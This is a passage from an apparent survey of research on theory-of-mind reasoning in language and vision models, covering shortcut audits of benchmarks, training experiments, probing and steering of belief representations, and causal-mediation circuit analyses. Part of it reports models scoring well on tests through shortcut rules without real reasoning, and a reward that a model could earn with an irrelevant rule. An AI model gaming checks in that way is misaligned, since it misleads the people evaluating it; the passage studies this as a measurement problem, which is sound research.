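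Strachan and colleagues then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or was neutral. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the remark suggested knowledge or was neutral, so its higher score on the original test probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. Its lower score on the original test came from caution, as it usually answered that the story did not give enough information. When asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

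### An audit of eight tests

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues developed a general procedure for finding shortcuts. They had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of text stories with questions about beliefs up to the fourth order. The model got more than 95% of the third- and fourth-order questions right, but only 89.5% of the first- and second-order ones. They suspected a shortcut because deeper nesting should make a question harder.

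Their audit starts with a small sample of questions and correct answers, balanced across question types, orders of belief and answers. A language model reads the sample and proposes rules that might work without any reasoning about minds, such as "name the place where the object was last seen". The researchers turn each rule into a short program $h_k$ and run it on a separate set of questions, $D_{\text{probe}}$. The rule's accuracy is

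$$A(h_k) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{probe}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{probe}}} \mathbf{1}\{h_k(x) = y\},$$

where $x$ is a story with its question and options, $y$ is the right answer, and the term in the sum is 1 if the rule gets the answer right and 0 otherwise.

They compare this with a baseline $A_0$, which is the better of guessing at random and always giving the most common answer. A rule counts as a plausible shortcut if

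$$A(h_k) - A_0 \geq 0.2$$

and the difference is statistically significant. On a test with four equally common answers, for example, a rule has to get at least 45% right. The researchers repeat the search three times.

A separate check looks for cues in the wording, such as the length of an option or the number of words it shares with the story. For each cue $Z$, the researchers compute its mutual information with $Y$, which records whether an answer is correct. This is the amount by which knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the answer:

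$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z), \qquad \text{where } H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before one looks at the cue, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Zhong and colleagues divide the difference between the two by $H(Y)$, so that a cue unrelated to the answer scores 0 and one that fully determines it scores 1. They average the scores over all the cues and flag a test if the average is at least 0.15.

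Suppose each question has two options and the longer one is right 70% of the time. Length then scores 0.12, or 0.19 if the longer option is right 75% of the time. Averaging the scores of several cues can hide a serious problem, because one cue that always reveals the answer, averaged with six useless ones, gives 0.14 and passes.

A test fails the audit if it fails either check. Four of the eight did, all of them in text:

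| Test | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost person left | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent one; for containers, the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Reject any option containing "does not provide"; say that a person knows something if their name is in the short version of the context | 86% of the questions to which the rules apply |
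| ToMi | Name the last container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first if it contains "beginning" | 75% overall |

Nathan is the outermost person in the Hi-ToM question "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are?" If he leaves before the others, he misses all later moves, so the right answer is the place where he last saw the beans. The rule can fail if Jack leaves first and Nathan then sees someone move the beans, because Nathan knows that Jack missed the move. Stories in which this changes the answer must be rare in Hi-ToM, or the rule would not be right so often.

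The ToMi result is less damaging than it looks, because a question about where an apple "really" is does not concern anyone's belief, and naming the last container is the right way to answer it. But ToMi's total score includes such questions, so a model can score well even if it answers few belief questions correctly.

Two other text tests, OpenToM and ToMATO, passed the audit, as did the two multimodal tests, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, which have questions about people in household scenes. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts to be more of a problem for questions that only require tracking where things are and who saw them move than for questions about intentions. They acknowledge that their method may miss some shortcuts, so a pass means only that the audit found none.

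The existence of a shortcut also doesn't show that a particular model uses it. The rules beat GPT-4o by more than 10 points on the four tests that failed, so GPT-4o can't have been applying them consistently. Even a model trained on Hi-ToM does not always learn the rule. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models on four tests, including Hi-ToM. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored only 43% to 57% on Hi-ToM, depending on the training method, whereas the rule would score 95%. The training data included just 720 Hi-ToM questions, which may have been too few.

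### Training on a flawed test

To find out what models learn from a test with shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues next trained two Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ExploreToM and then tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM.

The study compared three training methods. In supervised training, the model learns to produce the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning with reasoning, the model makes eight attempts at each question, writing a chain of thought and an answer each time. A program gives one point for the right format and one for the right answer, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The third method is reinforcement learning without the chain of thought.

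| Training on ExploreToM | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three training methods brought both models above 93% on ExploreToM but made them worse on Hi-ToM. The larger model had almost no advantage after training, perhaps because a simple rule takes little capacity to learn. Other language models rated the logical consistency of the reasoning traces at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after it.

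Hi-ToM is an imperfect test here because it has its own shortcut. Although the lower scores do not directly measure a loss of reasoning about minds, they show that what the models learned from ExploreToM did not transfer. For instance, naming the last container mentioned in a Hi-ToM story would often give the object's real location rather than where someone believes it is.

These results cast doubt on an earlier conclusion about ExploreToM, a test built with a program that searches for stories models find difficult. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on it, and that training on its stories raised accuracy by about 27 points. The survey takes this gain as evidence that models can learn the task from suitable data. But the gain could also come from learning the shortcuts, since two simple rules are enough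 to score 87%.

More capable models also have very uneven scores. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% to 88% on one text test but less than 61% on ToMBench-Hard, a text test designed to defeat shortcuts. People scored 87% on ToMBench-Hard. The paper attributes the models' high scores to template matching, but the gap alone doesn't prove this, because ToMBench-Hard might require harder inferences that people can still make.

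### Training on the tests that passed

On the tests that passed the audit, reinforcement learning with reasoning did better than supervised training. Zhong and colleagues used 80% of the questions in each multimodal test to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the rest to test it:

| Training | MMToM-QA, text only | MMToM-QA, text and video | MuMA-ToM, text and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 45.0% | 43.3% |
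| Supervised | 73.0% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 78.5% | 83.3% | 81.1% |

With video, reinforcement learning beat supervised training by an average of 7.45 points. Zhong and colleagues also report a figure of 10.55, which does not match these scores.

With text and no video, reinforcement learning reached 78.5% on MMToM-QA, which is higher than supervised training reached with video. Adding video raised the score by only 4.8 points, to 83.3%, so most of that score doesn't depend on working out from the video what someone saw or did.

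One possible explanation is that the written descriptions contain enough information to answer most questions properly, in which case the model might be reasoning about minds, but from text. The questions and options may instead contain patterns that the audit missed. The audit could not have revealed that the video is often unnecessary, because it checks for simple rules that give the right answer, and careful reasoning from a written description is not such a rule. A multimodal test can therefore pass the audit even if it is a poor test of vision.

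Video added 4.8 points with reinforcement learning and 1.3 points with supervised training, so reinforcement learning may have trained the model to use the video better. The 4.8-point gain is close to what frames added for several models on the short films of MoMentS. There is no text-only score for MuMA-ToM, so it is unclear how much of the 81.1% depends on video.

When Zhong and colleagues tested the trained model on MMToM-QA scenes set in places such as ancient Egypt and outer space instead of an apartment, its average score fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.3 for the model with supervised training. This makes it less likely that the trained model had only memorised details of the apartment, but it could still be relying on a pattern in the wording of the questions, which would carry over to the new settings.

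The text tests give stronger evidence about what the models learned. On OpenToM, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 83.1% after supervised training. Both methods reached 95% on first-order questions, so the difference came mainly from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%) and questions about characters' attitudes. When trained only on first-order questions, the model got 74.3% of second-order questions right after reinforcement learning and 65.3% after supervised training, compared with 45.7% without training.

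They also had GPT-5 change a few words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer was reversed. On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised training. If $a$ is the accuracy on the original stories and $c$ the accuracy on the changed ones, then the share of correctly answered originals whose changed versions are also answered correctly must be at least

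$$\frac{a + c - 1}{a}.$$

This gives 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised training. A model that relied on an unchanged feature of the story would give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong. The results suggest that reinforcement learning made the model respond more to the facts that determine the answer, at least in text. Zhong and colleagues did not change the videos in this way.

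Without a chain of thought, the model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers scored 78.7% on OpenToM, lower than the supervised model. But the supervised model was not trained on examples of reasoning, so the study cannot show whether such examples would have let it match reinforcement learning with a chain of thought.

Training can still produce misleading gains when some of the tests have failed the audit. Oh and colleagues rewarded models for writing a short if-then rule about the story before answering, such as what a barista will do if she believes her pitcher contains oat milk. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 11 points over free reasoning on both Hi-ToM and ToMi, the two of their tests that failed the audit. It gained 4.6 points on OpenToM and 0.3 on BigToM, another text test, where it already scored about 93% and had little room to improve. Even so, the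 average gain of 7.2 points across all models and tests probably overstates how much the method improves reasoning about minds. The reward also depended only on the format and the final answer, so a model could earn it with a false or irrelevant rule.

### How far do word statistics go?

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues investigated how much success on false-belief tasks can come from learning which words tend to follow which. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on written stories.

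In one story, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is present. The story ends with an unfinished sentence about where David thinks the wine is or where he looks for it. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log p(\text{garage}) - \log p(\text{fridge}).$$

A positive value indicates the garage, which is the right answer only if David missed the move. The researchers used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. Every version mentioned both places twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and which came last, so a rule such as "name the last place mentioned" would be right only half the time.

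Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best got 74.5% right and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people who had done the same task in an earlier study got about 82.7%. Model accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if the probabilities predict people's answers so well that knowing what David saw no longer helps, then experience of language could in principle explain how people do the task. Otherwise, people must be using something more. Knowing what David saw still helped a great deal with all 41 models. The model whose probabilities best matched people's answers explained 26% of the variation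 between passages.

Word statistics fully accounted for one smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old, wrong place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The effect was about as large in people as in the average model. One possible reason is that speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt that the person is right. People evidently respond to such cues too, but that cannot explain why what David had seen affected their answers so much more than the models' answers.

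These figures do not show what the best current models can do, because Trott and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Claude and measured the probability of the next words without letting the models reason first. Some larger open models, with about 70 billion parameters, did no better than the best of the 41.

The 74.5% figure also does not measure how much a model relies on shortcuts. A model trained to predict text might learn a crude association between leaving a room and looking in the old place, or it might learn to track what David knows, because that also helps predict the next word. Both would be learned from word statistics, and both could produce the same answers to these stories, so distinguishing between them requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

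## Can another agent's belief be read from a model's internal activity?

A simple classifier can often detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement matches what a character believes, and changing that activity changes the model's answers. The best evidence that the classifier detects the character's belief, and not just the truth or the right answer, comes from text-only models. The two main studies with video used training labels that do not distinguish the character's belief from the other two.

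### Probing and steering

To probe a model, researchers give it a story followed by a statement about someone's belief, and record what one attention head outputs at the last token. In many models with about 7 billion parameters this output is a vector $x$ of 128 numbers. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement matches the belief, $\theta$ contains one weight for each number in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples, while the model itself stays the same. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. They prefer simple probes because a more complex classifier may pick up signals that the model itself does not use, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains.

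Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, and training gives $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. If the head's output is $x = (0.6, 0.4)$, then $\theta \cdot x + b = 1.8 + 1.6 - 5 = -1.6$ and $p$ is 0.17. The probe therefore classifies the statement as not matching the belief.

Steering uses the same weights to change the model's activity while it runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sigma \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

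Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activity along the probe's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. In the example, the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 3$, the output becomes $(0.96, 0.88)$ and $p$ rises to 0.80. The rise in $p$ follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment tests whether the model's answer also changes.

### Probes on written stories

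Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied both methods to text-only models. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Each statement about the pitcher has two labels:

| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Noor believes it | It is true |
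|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The labels agree in only half of the cases, so a probe that detected only the truth would get 50% on Noor's belief. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, many heads carried information about the truth, but most were at chance on the belief. A group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80%. Separate signals for "almond" and "Noor saw the swap" cannot predict the label, either alone or in a weighted sum, so the model must already have combined the information for the probe to reach this accuracy.

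Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral towards the state in which the character believes a false statement. Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories in which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect. The results for DeepSeek-7B were much less convincing. False-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, and the share with both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

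The direction found with questions about beliefs also helped Mistral predict actions. When the character had a false belief, accuracy rose from 30% to 40%.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) challenged this work for testing models of only one size and leaving possible confounds uncontrolled. They probed 12 text-only models. Their largest probes had 16,385 parameters, so they might have fitted accidental patterns. To check, they shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, a test based on the control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe that still does well with shuffled labels is fitting patterns unrelated to belief. The retrained probes performed at chance, which supports the original finding.

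But Bortoletto and colleagues found that even prompt changes that left the story intact, such as adding ten random tokens to the statement, could lower the probes' accuracy on the character's belief. The signal for the true state of the world was more stable, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, and it appeared in earlier layers.

### A grid world with three rooms

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to video with a test called GridToM. The agents are two coloured triangles that move around a 10-by-7 grid with three rooms. The white agent enters the red room and closes the door while the yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then enters the green room and either leaves its door open or closes it. Finally, the white agent moves to the purple room.

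The question is which room the yellow agent believes the white agent is in. The answer is purple if the green door was open (a true belief) and red if it was closed (a false belief). Combining 27 maps, two starting positions, two orientations, six movement sequences and two door states gives 1,296 video-text pairs.

The models received seven frames and a written account of the story. Li and colleagues used 148 samples to train and validate one probe per attention head, for a total of 1,024 probes in LLaVA-Next-Video and 784 in Qwen2-VL. Many heads from the middle to the last layers separated the "true" examples from the "false" ones, but heads in the first layers did not. The researchers suggest that the signal persists to the last layers because the grid world is so simple.

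They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate and tested the models on 500 other samples. Twelve people answered 100 questions each for comparison. These are the results for first-order questions, with video and text:

| | Door open (true belief) | Door closed (false belief) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |
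| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | 63.8% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, steered | 60.4% | 97.4% | 31.2% |

The last column is the most informative because the two versions of a story have opposite answers. Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video almost always named the same room for both versions. Steering made its answers depend on the door more often, but it still got both versions right only 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing each answer independently.

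Qwen2-VL improved by 34 points on stories with an open door and did not get worse on the others. However, its steered scores cannot all be correct. If it got 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other right, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported score is 31.2%.

Second-order questions were harder. Steering raised the share answered correctly in both versions from 0.2% to 10.2% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 15.4% to 24.2% for Qwen2-VL. People answered both versions correctly 99.8% of the time.

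It is also unclear how much this depends on vision. The written account states whether the yellow agent can see outside the green room, so the heads may carry information from the text. With video alone, the steered models scored between 51% and 55% on each version of the first-order questions, close to chance. People scored 84.6% with the door open and 99.8% with it closed.

### What else could the probe be detecting?

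GridToM's labels allow more than one explanation for a probe's success. In the open-door stories, the "true" examples contained the correct statement about the yellow agent's belief and the "false" examples contained the incorrect one. Since the yellow agent had seen everything, the correct statement was also true of the world, so a probe could separate the examples by detecting what was true of the world, without tracking the agent's belief.

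In the closed-door stories, the "true" examples showed the scene as the yellow agent saw it, with everything beyond the door hidden, while the "false" examples showed the whole grid. A probe could tell them apart by detecting that part of the picture was missing. Neither comparison isolates what the yellow agent believes. Li and colleagues found that steering towards the yellow agent's view helped more than steering towards the all-seeing view. This suggests that the two directions differ, but not that either represents a belief.

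*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) added controls that GridToM lacked. It probed four multimodal models on a cooperative grid game in which two agents hold levers that open gates and a third has to pass through. The probes were 78% to 94% accurate on statements about, for example, whether one agent saw the third cross.

Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to between 47% and 52%. When the researchers retrained the probes on examples that all showed the whole grid, accuracy changed by no more than two points, so the probes had not been relying on part of the picture being hidden. Some captions said that the agent could not see the event, but that phrase alone gave accuracy near chance.

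These controls do not rule out the possibility that the probe detects whether a statement is correct. Shuffling the labels shows only that the probe's accuracy depends on a real pattern in the data, and the correctness of the statements is one such pattern. Separate probes for what an agent sees, what it knows and what it should do also had overlapping directions, with cosines between 0.26 and 0.58 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Such overlap would be expected if all three probes partly detected correct statements, although related mental states might also produce it.

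The timing is also odd, because in Qwen2-VL the best head's probe was already 100% accurate a quarter of the way through an episode, when the crossing had probably not happened yet. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the representation forms early. But the distance between the lever and the gate is fixed from the start and determines whether the agent will be able to see, so the probe may be detecting the layout or the wording of the statement.

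The models often did not use whatever the probes detected. The probe for InternVL2.5 was 93% accurate, but when asked whether an agent had seen an event that happened out of the agent's sight, the model was right only 2% of the time.

### Steering with first-person video

Liu and colleagues developed VisionToM (March 2026) for videos without narration and tested it on the first-person videos of EgoToM. The method steers the model with two directions, one for attention to the image and one for the task.

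To find the image direction, the researchers made small changes to the pixels, chosen to push the model towards a wrong answer. These changes reduced LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy on goals from 61.5% to 29.1%. For each head, they then averaged the difference between its activity on the original and the altered frames over $S$ samples:

$$\delta_V = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left( x_i^{\text{original}} - x_i^{\text{altered}} \right).$$

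To find the task direction, the researchers kept the video the same and compared the model's activity for the right answer with its activity for wrong answers. A single average would not work well because answers can be wrong in different ways, so they grouped the wrong answers into clusters. For each cluster, they trained a small network to predict the change that would turn the activity for a wrong answer into the activity for the right one.

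Probes then identified which heads to steer. Heads sensitive to the altered pixels were spread over many layers and were similar for all three kinds of question. Heads sensitive to the right answer were concentrated in the middle layers and differed between the kinds of question. The researchers used 30% of the questions to find the directions and tested the models on the rest:

| Steering | LLaVA-Next-Video-7B: goals | Beliefs | Actions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: goals | Beliefs | Actions |
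|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| Random direction | 62.1% | 39.2% | 25.4% | 86.2% | 43.6% | 39.1% |
| Image direction only | 73.2% | 39.2% | 25.3% | 89.8% | 45.3% | 40.3% |
| Task direction only | 72.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 89.0% | 50.9% | 49.2% |
| Both directions | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% | 91.5% | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| Both, reversed | 50.6% | 20.6% | 10.1% | 79.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |

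The steered 72-billion-parameter model did better than people on goals, but not on beliefs or actions. On beliefs, it beat two unsteered newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, which both scored 51.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less from steering, going from 35.6% to 42.0% on beliefs and from 31.1% to 37.6% on actions.

In LLaVA-Next-Video, the image direction alone raised accuracy on goals by almost 12 points but hardly changed accuracy on beliefs. This fits the earlier finding that almost any frame helps in inferring a wearer's goal.

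The clearest sign that the steering affects something relevant is that reversing the directions lowered LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy on actions to 10.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. General damage to the model would normally leave accuracy near chance or produce unusable answers. Liu and colleagues report unusable answers as the main problem only at much greater steering strengths. But the task direction comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it may encode only that an option is correct, rather than anything specific about the wearer's mind.

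The models' open-ended answers are some evidence against this, because there are no options to recognise. The share of LLaVA-Next-Video's answers about beliefs that were both true and informative rose from 19.2% to 30.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's largest gain was on goals, from 9.4% to 35.4%, but mostly because it gave fewer uninformative answers. The share of its answers that were true rose only from 76.1% to 78.2%.

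Directions found on EgoToM also improved accuracy on another test, MMToM-QA. Given only video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 47.0% of the two-option belief questions correctly without steering and 64.3% with it. The directions are therefore not tied to the details of one set of videos, but they could represent correct answers in general rather than another agent's beliefs.

### What successful steering adds

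Successful steering shows that the activity affects the answers. If a random direction of the same size has no effect, this rules out a general disturbance as the explanation. These results do not establish what the direction represents.

Majumdar and colleagues used CLEVR, a test with pictures of simple geometric objects, only as a check that their steering worked. Steering Gemma-4 along its direction for shape raised its accuracy on counting questions from 20% to 80%, while steering along its direction for counting raised it only to 46%. The larger improvement is weak evidence that the shape direction represents number, and an improvement on belief questions is similarly weak evidence that a direction represents belief.

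Steering can also change answers without making them better overall. In the grid game, reversing the sign of Gemma-4's belief direction changed its accuracy by 33 points when the agent had seen the event, and by an equal and opposite amount when the agent had not. DeepSeek-7B showed a similar tradeoff.

Researchers have a similar dispute about what a model itself treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained on true and false statements may track how coherent or likely a statement is. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) judged text-only models' internal representations of truth by four criteria: whether they are accurate, affect behaviour, are coherent with one another and work across subjects. They found strong accuracy and reliable effects on behaviour in large models, but only moderate coherence. Successful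 probing and steering mainly address accuracy and effects on behaviour.

A stricter test for another agent's belief is to steer the model along the direction thought to represent that belief, then ask about the real state of the world. If the direction is specific to the belief, steering should not change the answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran a similar test with text in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models a text in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Changing the part of the models' activity that held the colour affected answers about the real cup as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A probe could therefore read "blue" from this activity without finding anything that marks it as Anna's belief.

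Even a signal that separates belief from reality might not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used causal mediation to find attention heads in text-only models that track whether any representation, including an outdated photograph, differs from the current state of the world.

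## What computation produces a correct false-belief answer?

In the text-only model that researchers have traced most closely, a correct answer depends on attention heads in the middle layers, which signal whether a character's belief is out of date, and heads in later layers, which then fetch either the old or the current location. Sahin and colleagues found that the middle-layer heads respond in much the same way to copied variables in computer code, so they are not specific to reasoning about minds. An earlier account explains how a model links each character to what that character knows. Both accounts are based on written prompts, and the closest tests with images cover the locations of objects rather than beliefs.

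### Causal mediation with one pair of prompts

Causal mediation measures how much one component of a model affects the answer. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save the output of one attention head. They then run it on a target prompt, replacing that head's output with the saved one. Any change in the answer must come from the replacement.

In a target prompt used by Sahin and colleagues, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob, the owner, then moves it to Juniper Lane. A model asked where Alice would go to find the truck should answer Elm Avenue.

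The source prompt swaps the streets. The truck starts on Juniper Lane, and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue before she drives away. The correct answer is again Elm Avenue, but this time it is correct because her belief is up to date.

Copying a head's output from the source prompt to the target should change nothing if the head carries only the name "Elm Avenue". If the head instead carries the information that Alice's belief is up to date, the model should answer as though she knows about the move in the target story and shift towards Juniper Lane. Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both prompts, so copying the source's answer could not explain that shift.

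The researchers measure the shift in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If $f(p)[y]$ is the logit of answer $y$ after prompt $p$, the score of a head is

$$s = \big(f(p^{*})[y_c] - f(p^{*})[y_t]\big) - \big(f(p)[y_c] - f(p)[y_t]\big),$$

where $p$ is the normal run on the target prompt, $p^{*}$ is the run with the copied output, $y_t$ is the target's right answer and $y_c$ is the answer expected if the head carries the property in question. Suppose Elm Avenue normally gets 20 and Juniper Lane 14, and copying one head changes these to 18 and 15. The difference goes from −6 to −3, and the head scores 3.

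Sahin and colleagues used three kinds of prompt pair to separate a head that signals an outdated belief from one that carries the answer:

| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Expected answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is outdated | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees the move (Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move (Elm) | Juniper |
| The answer | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses the move (Juniper) | The same | Juniper |
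| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees the move (Juniper) | The same | Juniper |

### Two groups of heads

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. They included stories about a food truck, dyed hair and a library book. Most of the heads that signal an outdated belief were in layers 29 to 35, and most of those that affect the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups.

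If the two steps are separate, each head's score when both properties change should be close to the sum of its scores when only one changes. Across Qwen's 1,920 heads, this sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual scores, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two sets of single-change scores taken separately. For Gemma-2-27B, the sum's correlation was 0.99. The effects therefore combine very regularly, but correlation ignores scale, and they don't add up exactly. In the best-fitting weighted sum for Qwen, the outdated-belief scores had a weight of 1.01 and the answer scores only 0.79.

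### Photographs and Python

The researchers then tested versions of the task that don't ask about anyone's beliefs. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the question is where the picture shows the truck. Psychologists have used similar "false photograph" tasks with preschoolers since 1990. The Python version starts with a list `a` whose second element is R. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy, so when the program changes the element in `a` to S, `b` still contains R. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` contains S as well.

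Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Heads' scores for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their scores for outdated photographs and at 0.87 with their scores for copied lists in code. The close match with code is striking because the programs contain no people, places or events.

Similar scores could still come from different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of the heads. For each head, they computed the average difference in activity between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task. They then added this difference, called a direction, to the head's activity while the model answered questions from the same task or a different one. On belief questions, directions from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, directions from beliefs by 20.9 and directions from code by 15.6, each relative to a random direction of the same size. Adding the directions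 to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

This comparison favored the belief directions, because the researchers derived and tested them on the same prompts. The transfer was weaker the other way. On photograph questions, belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions, and on code questions they had 36% of the effect of code directions. This may be partly because the researchers chose the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs. The three tasks evidently share a signal, but each may also use other signals.

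In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that signals "the first place mentioned" would look the same as one that signals "out of date". The researchers used the programs to separate these two possibilities. In one set of programs, the similarity of the heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) than with any measure of position (at most 0.21). In a more varied set, position had the stronger correlation, 0.41 against 0.29. The researchers therefore built pairs of programs in which the right answer was at exactly the same position. Copying the heads' outputs still had about 90% or more of its usual effect. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the code results, but the stories have had no such control.

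### How the signal reaches the answer

The first group of heads might influence where the later heads attend. To test this, Sahin and colleagues measured the attention of 26 heads in layers 42 to 46. On false-belief stories, these heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When they subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief activity just before layer 42, the current location got more attention than the old one. Adding the difference on true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

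The answers changed much less than the attention. The model gave the current location in only 5% of false-belief stories after the subtraction, and the old location in 31% of true-belief stories after the addition. Transferring only the altered queries, the vectors that determine where these heads attend, into an otherwise normal run reproduced about 30% of the shift in logits. The signal therefore affects the answer partly by directing attention, but this is probably not the main route.

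### Lookbacks: who knows what

A signal that a belief is outdated does not identify who holds it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) investigates how models connect characters with what they know. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

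Prakash and colleagues propose a mechanism they call a lookback. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a pattern of activity that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind. The model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model also copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and retrieve the information stored there.

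The model needs two lookbacks to answer. The binding lookback uses the IDs of Bob and the bottle to find the ID of the right drink, "first". The answer lookback uses that ID to fetch the word "beer". In Llama-3-70B, the main model in the study, the steps occur in this order:

| Layers | Where in the prompt | What the activity contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Their ordering IDs |
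| 33–38 | Drinks | The IDs of the character and object, and of the drink itself |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ID of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink's name |

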